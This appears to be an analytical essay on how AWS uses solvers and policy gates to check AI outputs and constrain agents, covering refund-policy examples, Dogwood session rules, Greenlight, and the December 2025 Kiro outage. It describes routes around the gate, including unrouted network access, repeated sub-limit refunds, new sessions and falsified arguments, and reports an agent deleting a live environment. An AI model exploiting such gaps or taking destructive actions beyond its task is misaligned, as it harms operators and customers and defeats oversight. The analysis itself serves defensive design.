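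An and colleagues measured how often the whole system goes wrong using ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about written documents with answers labelled by people. They made incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or negating a claim. The resulting set had 377 valid answers and 186 invalid ones. They ran the system three times on each answer, for a total of 1,689 decisions. It wrongly approved 10, or 0.6 percent, so they report a "soundness" of 99.4 percent.

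In logic, a sound method never approves a false conclusion. Here, "soundness" refers to a measured rate, and its denominator includes every answer the system did not approve.

| Method | Correct approvals (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | "Soundness" | Share of approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS system, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| AWS system, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% |
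| AWS system, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Three language models as judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistency between a model's answers | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% |

The strictest version of AWS's system approved only 15 percent of the answers it should have approved. A program that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100 percent. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they report the other figures alongside it. They chose it because companies with thousands of conversations a day want to know how likely a given conversation is to end in a wrong approval. An answer that isn't approved can go to a human or back to the chatbot for revision. The measure is a reasonable choice for a bank or an insurer, but a score of 99 percent on it is very different from being right 99 percent of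 the time. If wrongly rejected answers also count as errors, the system was right in 42.4 percent of its decisions.

In the paper, 94.4 percent of the system's approvals were correct, so about one in 18 was wrong. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an AWS post for start-ups, gives a figure of over 99 percent for the same benchmark.

The result also depends on the share of test answers that were wrong. The system approved 1.8 percent of the answers it should have rejected, so its soundness would have been 98.2 percent if every answer had been wrong. An and colleagues also caution that their artificial errors may not resemble the errors chatbots make.

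Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals by 63 percent compared with a single translation, but it also reduced correct approvals by 47 percent. Agreement therefore filters out some bad translations, but much of its effect comes from approving less often. It can't rule out a misreading that all three models share.

Human review helped more in a small case study. An and colleagues formalized an airline's refund policy and spent several hours correcting the formal version by hand. On 62 test cases, the share of valid answers that the system approved rose from 25 to 45.5 percent, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. These results are encouraging, but only 18 of the cases were answers the system should have rejected, and the reviewers had already used some of the tests while making their corrections.

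The reviewers had to settle questions that the document left open. It offered a refund for a delay of at least five hours but didn't make clear whether a passenger who still took the flight could claim one. Its general rule was that passengers who missed a flight that operated got no refund, but it listed exceptions elsewhere, such as for people denied boarding. The language model had turned both the general rule and the exceptions into absolute rules. The solver caught this second problem because the rules contradicted each other whenever the airline denied someone boarding.

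Other researchers look for translation errors by comparing translations. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a method that treats persistent disagreement between repeated translations as a sign that the original sentence is ambiguous. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula back into English, formalize that English again and have a solver compare the two formulas. They describe agreement as evidence of a faithful translation. It isn't proof, because an error in the first translation can carry over into the next two. If the model turned "at least 50" into "at least 5", the English version would also contain a 5, and the two formulas would match.

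In AWS's system, only the solver's step is a proof, showing that a conclusion follows from particular formulas. The 99 percent figure measures how the whole system, including the language models, performed on one set of questions. A company with different documents could get a different result.

### Experiments with AI-written access policies

In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025), researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology had GPT-4 write IAM policies and used a solver to evaluate them. In one test, they gave the model 100 lists of specific requests to allow or deny. Every policy had correct syntax, and on average the policies handled 83.82 percent of the listed requests correctly.

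The researchers also collected 47 reference policies, 40 of them from AWS user forums, and had a software engineer describe each one in loose English. GPT-4 wrote a policy from each description, and the solver compared it with the original in both directions. Most pairs were "incomparable", meaning that GPT-4's policy allowed some requests that the original denied and denied some that the original allowed. Vatsa and colleagues attribute this to the imprecise descriptions, which led to policies that were too broad.

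When the engineer used a structured notation instead, with lines such as "ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/", most of the results were much closer to the originals. But someone who can write such lines has already specified most of the policy. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do. Still, even a perfect model can't recover a detail that the description leaves out.

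*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) also reports subtle mistakes in policies that models wrote from even the most exact descriptions. In its example, a model asked to let developers read project files might allow access to "project-\*" when the right pattern was "project-data/\*". The broader pattern would also match a folder called "project-salaries". A solver could find this error immediately by comparing the model's policy with a correct one, but anyone who already had a correct policy wouldn't need the model's.

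Vatsa and colleagues gave the model no feedback from the solver. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), a paper from the company Sondera, describes a full loop similar to AWS's. Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafted Cedar policies from an agent's instructions. Cedar's own tools checked the syntax, schema and logic, and the model could retry up to three times. A second language model then judged whether the policies matched the original instructions.

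Mondl and colleagues tested it on 88 safety rules for an agent that works with medical records. GPT-5.2 had drafted the rules for another research team, which programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy restrictions that were in that team's software but not in the written rules. They then replayed recordings of earlier agent runs and counted how many their policies would have blocked.

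Their policies covered more of the 88 rules than the handwritten ones did. On prompts designed to make the agent break the rules, they blocked all 99 runs in which it tried to change a record, but they also blocked 253 of the 259 such runs on ordinary tasks. A single rule forbidding all changes would also have blocked all 99 runs, and it would have scored slightly higher on the ordinary tasks.

This doesn't show that the policies were wrong. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. The recorded agents may not have done so, in which case the policies were right to stop them. But we can't tell from a block rate whether a policy is accurate or too strict, and Mondl and colleagues set out to measure coverage, not whether the agent could still do its job. They warn that developers tend to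 switch off protections that interfere too often.

Neither experiment measured how much solver feedback helps a model write policies with the intended meaning. A good test would have a model write policies from many plain-English descriptions, with and without feedback, and count how many in each group are equivalent to trusted reference policies. The solver comparison that Vatsa and colleagues used would suit this test.

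### Why this part of AWS's record carries over best

The proofs of the IAM engine and of Cedar's formal model each cover one program, so an AI-written program would need its own specification and proof. Zelkova and Cedar Analysis require no new proof for each policy. AWS did the difficult work once, when it gave the policy language a mathematical meaning, and the tools analyze an AI-written policy in that language the same way as any other. Of AWS's verification work, this is the closest match to what people now want from AI, because the solver examines the policy the AI actually wrote and covers every request.

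Solvers can check access policies because policy languages are so limited. Cedar has no loops and a policy can't change any stored data, so a tool can turn a whole policy into a formula. General programming languages lack these restrictions, and an AI model that writes ordinary code can easily produce something a solver can't analyse. Policies also often come with a ready-made specification. A solver can compare a changed policy with the old version, and for a new policy, a security team may already have limits that no policy should exceed. Most software has no such specification, so it is much harder to tell whether one written by an AI is faithful to what the program should do.

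Amazon's record is least applicable when a model writes the first policy for a new application from a plain-English description, because there is no old version to compare it with and the general limits may be loose. The solver can still reject contradictions and blanket permissions, but people have to check the rest. The solver can help them by producing concrete cases. Many people who would struggle to review a formula could say whether a customer who orders 73 limited-edition units should get a discount. Automated Reasoning checks already uses a solver to generate test cases from the formalized rules for people to review. Companies that let AI models write their access policies would do well to require such a review whenever the solver finds that a draft allows something new.

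## A rule-checking gate between an AI agent and its tools

AWS enforces policies on AI agents with software that sits between the language model and the tools it can use. The software checks each action the model proposes before it happens. AWS assumes the model may propose any action, and it doesn't try to prove anything about the model.

A gate between an agent and its tools is possible because a language model produces only text. Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, points out that an agent affects the outside world only through tools that make payments, change files or call other services. He argues that better training and prompts help an agent succeed more often but can't guarantee safety, because people use agents for their ability to find routes to a goal that nobody planned. AWS adds that language models don't reliably distinguish commands from data. In an attack called prompt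 injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or a customer's message, and the model may follow them.

AWS considered two other ways to control agents and found neither sufficient. The first is for engineers to fix the sequence of steps in advance, but the result is a conventional program with a chatbot interface. The second is to have people approve every action, but they get tired and start approving without reading.

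Amazon announced its gate, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, in December 2025, and S&P Global (2026) still listed it as a preview in January. It became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

### Following one refund request

Suppose an online shop runs a customer service agent on AgentCore, and a customer writes that a $120 pair of headphones arrived broken. The agent first requests a list of its tools from AgentCore Gateway, which sits between the agent and those tools. The Gateway evaluates the shop's policies with the arguments of any future call left blank, a technique called partial evaluation, and omits any tool for which the policies would deny every possible call. The list includes the refund tool because the policies allow some refunds, but it omits a tool for deleting customer accounts because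 no policy permits its use.

The model gets its tool names from this list, which leaves out hidden tools. It might still guess a hidden tool's name or find it in a document, so AWS's conclusion that an agent can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists is slightly too strong. The Gateway would deny such a call anyway, so hiding the tool mainly prevents pointless attempts.

The model now proposes a call to the refund tool, with the order's details and an amount of 120. The call is still only text. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, sends it to the Gateway with a signed token that identifies the user. The Gateway turns the call into a Cedar request that lists the user, the tool, the gateway and the arguments.

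Two of AWS's published examples, slightly simplified, can serve as the shop's policies:

- permit a refund if the user is "refund-agent" and the amount is less than $500
- forbid a refund if the order date is more than 90 days ago

The headphones cost $120 and the customer bought them last week, so the permit applies and the forbid doesn't. Cedar returns "allow", and the Gateway calls the refund tool. If the model had proposed $620, the permit would not have applied. Cedar denies any request that no permit covers, so the Gateway would not have called the tool. The agent could then pass the customer to a human, as AWS's David Richardson suggested to VentureBeat for refunds above a $100 limit.

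Denying requests by default makes some mistakes less dangerous. Amazon's announcement gave the example of a rule that blocks all refunds over $1,000. Translated literally, this rule becomes a forbid policy, and a gateway with no other policy would refuse every refund. A shop using it would notice quickly and add a permit policy. If the gateway allowed everything by default, a forgotten rule would leave the agent with too much power, and the shop might not notice until it had lost money.

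### What the gate guarantees

If a call goes through the Gateway and the policy denies it, the call does not run. In symbols, for every call c that goes through the Gateway:

executed(c) → allowed(c)

For the shop's policies, a solver can also show that allowed(c) → amount(c) < 500. Together these give executed(c) → amount(c) < 500.

Neither step refers to the model, so the conclusion holds even if an attacker has taken control of the model, the model has invented the whole order, or the shop replaces the model next year. The main attraction of a verified boundary is that the shop doesn't need to prove that a language model will never propose a $620 refund, which nobody knows how to do.

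The guarantee rests on assumptions about the software around the model. AWS's proofs about Cedar don't cover the code that turns a tool call into a Cedar request or acts on the answer, and the CedarJava flaws were in this kind of code. The policy must also be enforced. AWS offers a LOG_ONLY mode, which records what a policy would have decided but blocks nothing. Teams can use it to try out a new policy, but they have to remember to switch to ENFORCE afterward.

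Brooker also notes that nobody should be able to manipulate the tools into causing unexpected side effects. Rules are easy to write for a refund tool that takes an amount and an order number. They are much harder to write for a tool that runs any database command, because the rule's author would have to anticipate what each possible command does.

The most important condition is that the agent's calls go through the Gateway. AWS limits its claim to traffic "routed through the Gateway". According to Brooker, agents can't avoid the Gateway because AgentCore Runtime, the isolated environment in which they run, stops them from sending network packets anywhere else. The policy engine needs this second barrier to be effective, so a company that runs its agents elsewhere has to build an equivalent. Otherwise, an agent with a password for the payment system and an open network connection can issue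 a refund without going through the Gateway. A coding agent that works directly with an engineer's credentials can bypass it too, which is why access rights became the central issue when Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was involved in an outage in December 2025.

### Forty refunds of $499

The shop's policy allows refunds under $500. An agent stuck in a loop or manipulated by an attacker could issue forty refunds of $499, totaling $19,960, and the Gateway would correctly approve each one. The guarantee implies only that n refunds total less than 500 × n dollars, and the policy doesn't limit n.

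Cedar alone can't enforce a rule that depends on earlier requests, because it evaluates one request at a time and gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before (InfoQ, 2026). Brooker suggests a rule that allows only one refund per order. To apply it, the Gateway would need a record of earlier refunds, and his sample Cedar policy doesn't refer to one.

This problem is worse for agents than for conventional software. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an AWS post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, explains that applications used to enforce the order of actions in their own code. A conventional refund program would look up the order, check that nobody had already refunded it, make the payment and record it. The access policy was one layer of protection on top of that. If an agent replaces the program, those checks disappear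 unless someone rebuilds them in the tools or the policies. The proofs about AWS's authorization engines still hold, but the engines now have to do work that application code used to do.

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source policy language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier actions. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. The AWS documentation page AWS's *Temporal policies* lists the main additions:

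- "formerly within" checks whether a matching event happened earlier, within a set time
- "since within" checks whether a condition has held ever since some earlier event
- "count" and "sum" add up matching events or the amounts in them

The Gateway records each session, a series of calls with the same session ID, and checks these conditions against that record at every new request.

With Dogwood, the shop could cap the total refund amount requested in a session, including the current request, at $1,000. Two refunds of $499 pass because they total $998. A third would bring the total to $1,497, so the Gateway denies it.

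However, the caller supplies the session ID, and AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. In customer service, each conversation would naturally be its own session, so a fraudster could open twenty conversations and persuade the agent to issue two refunds in each, without tampering with the session IDs.

| Rules in force | Refunds of $499 that pass | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Under $500 per refund | 40, and any number more | $19,960 and rising |
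| The same, plus $1,000 per session, in one session | 2 | $998 |
| The same, plus $1,000 per session, in twenty sessions | 40 | $19,960 |

To stop this, the shop needs a limit that spans sessions, for example in the payment system. A condition can also look back no more than 24 hours in Dogwood's record. When someone adds or changes a temporal policy, AWS ends the active sessions, and the new ones start with an empty history. Temporal policies don't control requests between a gateway and an agent runtime in a different AWS account or region.

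One of the documentation's examples uses "formerly within" to permit a sale of shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. A sale doesn't use up the approval, so on its own the rule lets an agent with one approval to sell 100 shares do so repeatedly until the hour is over. The rule's author can prevent this by using "since within" to require that no sale has gone through since the approval.

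### When the model supplies the facts

The shop's 90-day rule has a different weakness, which is that the model supplies the order date as an argument to the refund tool. If a customer wants a refund on a two-year-old order and the model gives last week's date, Cedar correctly finds that the rule doesn't forbid the refund, and the refund goes through.

AWS distinguishes between facts in the signed token, such as whether someone is a platinum customer, and arguments from the model, such as the quantity ordered. The model can't alter the token. AWS says Cedar will reject unexpected arguments. It would reject an amount of $620, but it can't distinguish a false date within the past 90 days from a true one.

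The simplest remedy is for the refund tool to take the order number and look up the date itself instead of relying on the model for it, which puts the check back into conventional code. Alternatively, a Dogwood rule can compare an argument with the result of an earlier call. In an example in AWS's guide to writing these policies, an agent may transfer money only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. This stops the agent from sending money to an account number it invented or copied wrongly. But if an attacker persuades the agent to look up the attacker's own account first, the transfer satisfies the rule.

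Allowed calls can also do harm when their arguments are true. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send e-mail. Each action may be harmless on its own, but together they let the agent e-mail the records to a stranger. Dogwood can express a rule against contacting outsiders after reading confidential data, which is one of InfoQ's examples. Someone still has to think of the dangerous combination and decide which data count as confidential.

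### Session rules that permit the wrong trades

AWS also lets a language model draft Dogwood policies from plain English, as it does for Cedar. Solver checks on these drafts have the same limits, and rules about sequences are harder for people to review because a reader has to consider possible histories as well as possible requests.

The post about temporal policies shows how easily errors slip in. It describes a bank's trading agent, lists seven requirements in English and gives Dogwood policies to implement them. In the republished version, several of these policies don't do what the text says:

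- One requirement limits trades to a total of $60,000 per session. The policy adds up amounts from requests for market prices, not from trades.
- Another removes the agent's power to trade after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser. The policy permits trades *unless* there was contact within the past 15 minutes, which is the reverse.
- All the policies are permits. Since Dogwood needs only one applicable permit and no applicable forbid, a trade that fails most of the requirements can still go ahead if it meets the conditions of one policy.

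Together, these policies would let the agent make a trade of any size once the adviser had been away for more than 15 minutes. The policies are teaching examples, and banks may never have used them. But three AWS employees, two of them engineers, wrote the post about their own system. A solver would not flag the reversed rule, because the rule is coherent. Testing would probably have caught the mistake, since the post includes a table of expected decisions for each policy, and in the table for this one the agent should lose the power to trade after 20 minutes.

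Dogwood is also new. Wiggers reports in *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* that its published reference interpreter is not ready for production, although AgentCore supports Dogwood. AWS limits each temporal policy to three temporal operators and each policy engine to 25 such policies, limits that are enough for a refund desk but may be too low for a bank.

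### Greenlight and the analysis of sequences

AWS launched a preview of AWS Greenlight in December 2026 to help organisations write and check these rules. Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026) reports that AWS's AI and automated reasoning teams worked on it together for 18 months. Julia White, AWS's chief marketing officer, told the magazine that companies were so unsure of their agents that they kept employees checking work they had meant to automate.

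Greenlight can draft rules from logs of agents' tool calls as well as from a company's documents. According to Help Net Security, it looks for conflicts between rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. It also shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked, so a team can check before deployment whether the rule would interfere with ordinary work. Greenlight installs approved rules in AgentCore Gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. It denies access to network destinations as well as tools by default, which partly addresses the problem of traffic that bypasses the gate.

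Its most interesting addition is the analysis of sequences of tool calls. Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, told Computertrends in *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* that the service examines possible combinations and returns a counterexample if one breaks a rule. If so, the shop could check whether its agent can ever refund more than $1,000 in one session. With only the $500 limit in place, Greenlight should find a sequence such as three refunds of $499. AWS has done very similar analysis on models of its storage protocols since 2011, and this approach suits agents better than checking requests one at a time.

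If the search finds no counterexample, Bice calls the result a mathematical proof that the agent stays within its limits. But he says the proof applies only to the rules and system that the customer has specified and modelled. For example, if the model leaves out new sessions, the search would miss the twenty-conversation fraud. Bice describes Greenlight as one tool among several and says there is no miracle cure for AI safety. The company's launch post is less careful. TechRadar's *It's truly unlike anything else out there today* quotes its claim that agents using Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

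Customers have so far provided little evidence either way. ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight* reports that Delta Air Lines wants to entrust parts of a journey to autonomous agents, that LoanLogics plans to audit mortgages against thousands of policies, and that Salesforce and ServiceNow plan to build the service into their own agent products. UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*, citing Fortune, says only that Delta, ServiceNow, LoanLogics and others are considering the service. A year earlier, the data security company Druva was similarly looking ahead when it told Amazon that it was excited to get started with Policy in AgentCore.

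Delta is the most informative case because it helped AWS develop Greenlight. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reports that Delta's agents still work under human supervision. Delta also built a kill switch that can cut off traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. Delta has evidently not yet decided that rules can replace either precaution.

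The announcements include no figures for how many harmful actions the gate has stopped, how many useful ones it has blocked, or how often customers later found their rules wrong. The experiment with medical records suggests that the gate could block many useful actions. A useful trial would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the gate, and count both completed tasks and violations.

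### Moving the problem into the rules

AWS's argument for the gate depends on rules being easier to reason about than agents, which is clearly true for refunds. A shop manager can read "less than $500" and decide whether that limit is right, while no one can inspect a language model and predict every refund it might propose. The rule also stays valid when the model changes, which happens every few months.

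Critics can reply that AWS has only moved the safety problem into the choice of rules, where its proofs help much less. Bice largely agrees. He declined to give Computertrends a general estimate of the time and money it takes to turn a company's principles into rules for agents. Legal, financial and other departments can make conflicting demands, and people have to settle those conflicts.

The objection is correct, but it is a poor reason to do without the gate. Companies already have to decide how much their employees may refund, and a written limit that software enforces is better than one that a persuasive customer can talk an agent out of. However, employees also use judgement where the rules are incomplete. A clerk who had just approved 39 refunds of $499 would probably ask a manager before approving another, while the Gateway would approve the fortieth.

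Some goals are also hard to express as limits on tool calls. Bice gives the example of an airline whose agent must never leave a passenger stranded. Delta could forbid its agent from cancelling a booking until it has confirmed a new one, and Dogwood could enforce this. But the new flight might leave three days later. And if a storm cancels the original flight and the agent does nothing, the passenger is stranded even though there was no tool call to deny. Because a gate can't make an agent act, the airline would need testing and supervision to find out whether its agent helps people when it should.

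This also limits what Greenlight can do about the error rate Garman used to promote it. His figure of 0.1 percent per step covers mistakes of every kind. If an agent tries to refund too much, the Gateway can block the call, but the customer still needs a correct refund. If the agent refunds $40 to the wrong customer, the call may not break any rule.

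## The Cost Explorer outage of December 2025

Coding agents often use an engineer's access rights to run commands that no gateway checks. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, the service that shows AWS customers what they are spending, failed in part of China while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer's permissions were too broad, but it denies that the AI was to blame.

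### What each side said

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their users and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

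Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) that was broader than expected. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

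The two accounts are mostly compatible. Amazon disputed the cause and importance of the outage, but TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that its statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration. It also said that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default, but not whether that setting was on. Someone therefore either approved the deletion or had chosen to let the agent work unattended. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that the setting was off.

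The scale of the outage is also less clear than it seems from the figure of 39 regions. AWS told The Decoder that the affected region was one of its two in mainland China. Quinn (2026) writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer failed throughout AWS's Chinese cloud, and that Kiro had torn down and replaced the environment through CloudFormation. Quinn, an AWS cost consultant and frequent critic of the company, gives no source for either detail.

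Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. A peer who reviews only an engineer's request for access may also never see the command that later deletes an environment.

### The disputed second incident

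The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving an AI tool. Three employees said the tool was Amazon Q Developer, an assistant that helps engineers write code, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*.

Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its rebuttal then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". After GeekWire covered the rebuttal, a spokesperson explained that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon therefore does not deny that an event occurred, only that it was an AWS outage. Its statement to The Decoder makes this slightly less clear by saying that AWS added safeguards after "these events", in the plural.

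Neither side has said publicly what Q did, which system failed or for how long. The incident therefore provides very little evidence about how agents use their permissions. In a separate attack in 2025, someone planted malicious instructions in a Q extension for a popular code editor. AWS traced this to an access token with the wrong scope, so the permissions around an AI tool were at fault there too.

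### A correct decision about a bad role

The IAM engine that AWS proved correct had been in service since early 2024, and nobody has suggested that it malfunctioned in December 2025. AWS hasn't published the engineer's IAM role, but suppose it contained a statement allowing every action on Cost Explorer's resources. A request to delete the environment would match that statement. Unless a deny statement also matched, the engine's specification would require it to return "allow", and refusing the deletion would be a bug.

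Let G be the set of requests that the role permits and N the set that the engineer's job requires. The engine allows only requests in G. A role is too broad when G contains requests outside N, and according to Amazon, the deletion was one of these. The engine's specification doesn't include N, so no proof about the engine could have prevented the deletion.

AWS has tools that could have found the excess permissions. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" implies that someone had an expectation. If that person had written it down as a policy, a solver could have searched for a request that the role allowed but the policy did not. A much looser rule would also have worked, for example that no engineer's role may delete a production environment. The solver needs some written rule to check the role against. Comparing the role with its previous version would have helped only if someone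 had recently widened it.

To apply such a rule, AWS would have to mark which environments are production or keep those in separate accounts. The rule would also need exceptions, because tools that update infrastructure sometimes delete a resource to replace it. If the engineer's job included replacing environments, then the deletion was in N after all, and the mistake was its timing or method. A policy can require approval for every deletion, but it can't separate sensible deletions from foolish ones. A gate on Kiro's tool calls would have needed the same rule.

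Giving the agent a narrower role than its user has is easier. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how a team at Kiro does this. The team runs the service that connects Kiro's users to language models, and an agent investigates its alarms. The agent can read the AWS accounts involved but can't change them. The team loses little through this restriction, because 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls only read information. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and left the decision to the engineer on call.

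With a role like that, the proof about the engine becomes useful, because any deletion the agent attempts is outside G and the engine must deny it. But the agent also can't carry out a repair, even an obvious one at night.

Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the health technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production without peer review, whether or not they use AI. This supports Amazon's diagnosis, but it also means AWS had given its engineers too much access before any agent used that access.

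### Was the agent's involvement a coincidence?

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. That shows only that it was possible. For a given task, the chance that someone or something misuses excess permissions to destroy a live system is

P(role is too broad) × P(destructive action, given that the role is too broad)

Amazon's explanation concerns the first factor. The agent's involvement was a coincidence only if the second factor is roughly the same for an agent as for a person.

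There are good reasons to think an AI agent was more likely than an engineer to cause this outage. Most engineers hold some permissions they never use, and the excess can be harmless for years because nobody thinks of using it. An agent that tries one route after another is more likely to find it. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is also an ordinary repair on a test system, but an engineer would usually know that customers depended on this one and would worry about taking it down. On the other hand, people do type destructive commands into the wrong window, and an agent can be told to check what depends on a system before changing it.

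The missing approval may be the most important detail. Amazon's comparison with "manual action" fails if AWS normally required a second person to approve manual changes but let Kiro make changes without that approval. The comparison is much stronger if the role let anyone skip the approval. The public accounts don't show which was the case.

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Counting the incidents that involved AI wouldn't show whether the tools make mistakes more common. Jacobs reports that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If AI tools were used in half of all production changes and had no effect on the risk, they would still be involved in about half of the outages.

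A proper comparison would need a record of every production change, including the harmless ones. For each change, Amazon would have to note:

- whether a person made it, an agent made it with approval at each step, or an agent made it unattended
- which permissions were available and which of them the person or agent used
- whether the change deleted or replaced anything, and whether an outage followed

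It would also have to compare similar tasks, since engineers may hand agents the easy ones, and it would need a large sample of changes. Suppose that people cause an outage in one change out of 10,000 and unattended agents in two out of 10,000. A standard statistical test would need roughly 230,000 changes from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing refused requests would probably reveal a difference sooner, because agents and people are likely to attempt forbidden deletions more often than they cause outages. But if an agent borrows its user's role, the logs may not show which of them made a request, which is another reason to give agents their own roles.

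An experiment would be even quicker. Amazon could set up copies of a production system with the same faults and the same overly broad role, ask engineers to repair some and agents to repair others, and count how many of each delete the environment. None of Amazon's statements about the outage mentions such a test. Until someone runs one, the claim of "coincidence" is unsupported. Kiro's choice probably mattered, because few engineers would delete a live service's whole environment to fix a fault, but this judgement rests on one poorly documented case.

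### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon had a similar argument with the Financial Times three weeks later about its shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts the newspaper's report of four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout. An internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a "regular weekly operations meeting".

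Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code and that AWS was not affected. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon concluded that "the cause was unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description, because the tool's advice contributed to the incident along with the outdated wiki and the engineer's decision.

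This incident also shows the limits of read-only access. A tool that can't change anything can still lead an authorized person to make a harmful change, and an access-control engine will allow the change because that person has permission to make it.

NDTV gives figures for two of the outages, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Q was partly responsible, according to the documents. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change to production without formal documentation and approval. If the figures are right, Amazon lost more than 50 times as many orders in the outage with no reported AI involvement, which supports its view that missing controls matter more than which tool an engineer used.

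Amazon responded by tightening those controls. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* lists ordering and payments among them. Engineers would need two people to review each change. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both statements may be true, because the reported rules cover everyone who changes those systems. In a note that CNBC obtained, Treadwell acknowledged that the company had not yet fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

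Two reviewers help only if they read the change. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96 percent didn't trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing. The survey came from SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool and so has an interest in the result. Quinn adds that Amazon was asking for more human review after laying off thousands of people. Roytburg puts the cuts at about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026.

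By the autumn, Amazon had softened its push for adoption. Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against ‘tokenmaxxing’* reports on a memo that calls the usual measures of AI use, such as the adoption rate, "deeply flawed" and tells engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing". But Amazon hasn't given up on autonomous coding. In November 2026, *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) announced that thousands of agents had written every line of a program that imitates AWS services on a developer's own computer, where deleting an environment removes only a local copy.

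## The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Two months before the Cost Explorer outage, AWS had a much larger failure in which no AI was at fault. Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to the database DynamoDB in US-EAST-1, AWS's region in northern Virginia. Other services there kept failing until the next afternoon. DynamoDB's engineers had been model checking parts of their designs for more than a decade, but the failure began in software they hadn't modelled, which keeps the database's internet address up to date.

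### How the address record became empty

To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the numeric address of a load balancer. The load balancer passes requests on to the database's servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and AWS constantly changes the DNS records as it adds capacity or machines fail.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes the two kinds of program that do this work. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. The DNS Enactors copy the plan into Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently, each in a separate group of data centres, so updates continue if one group fails.

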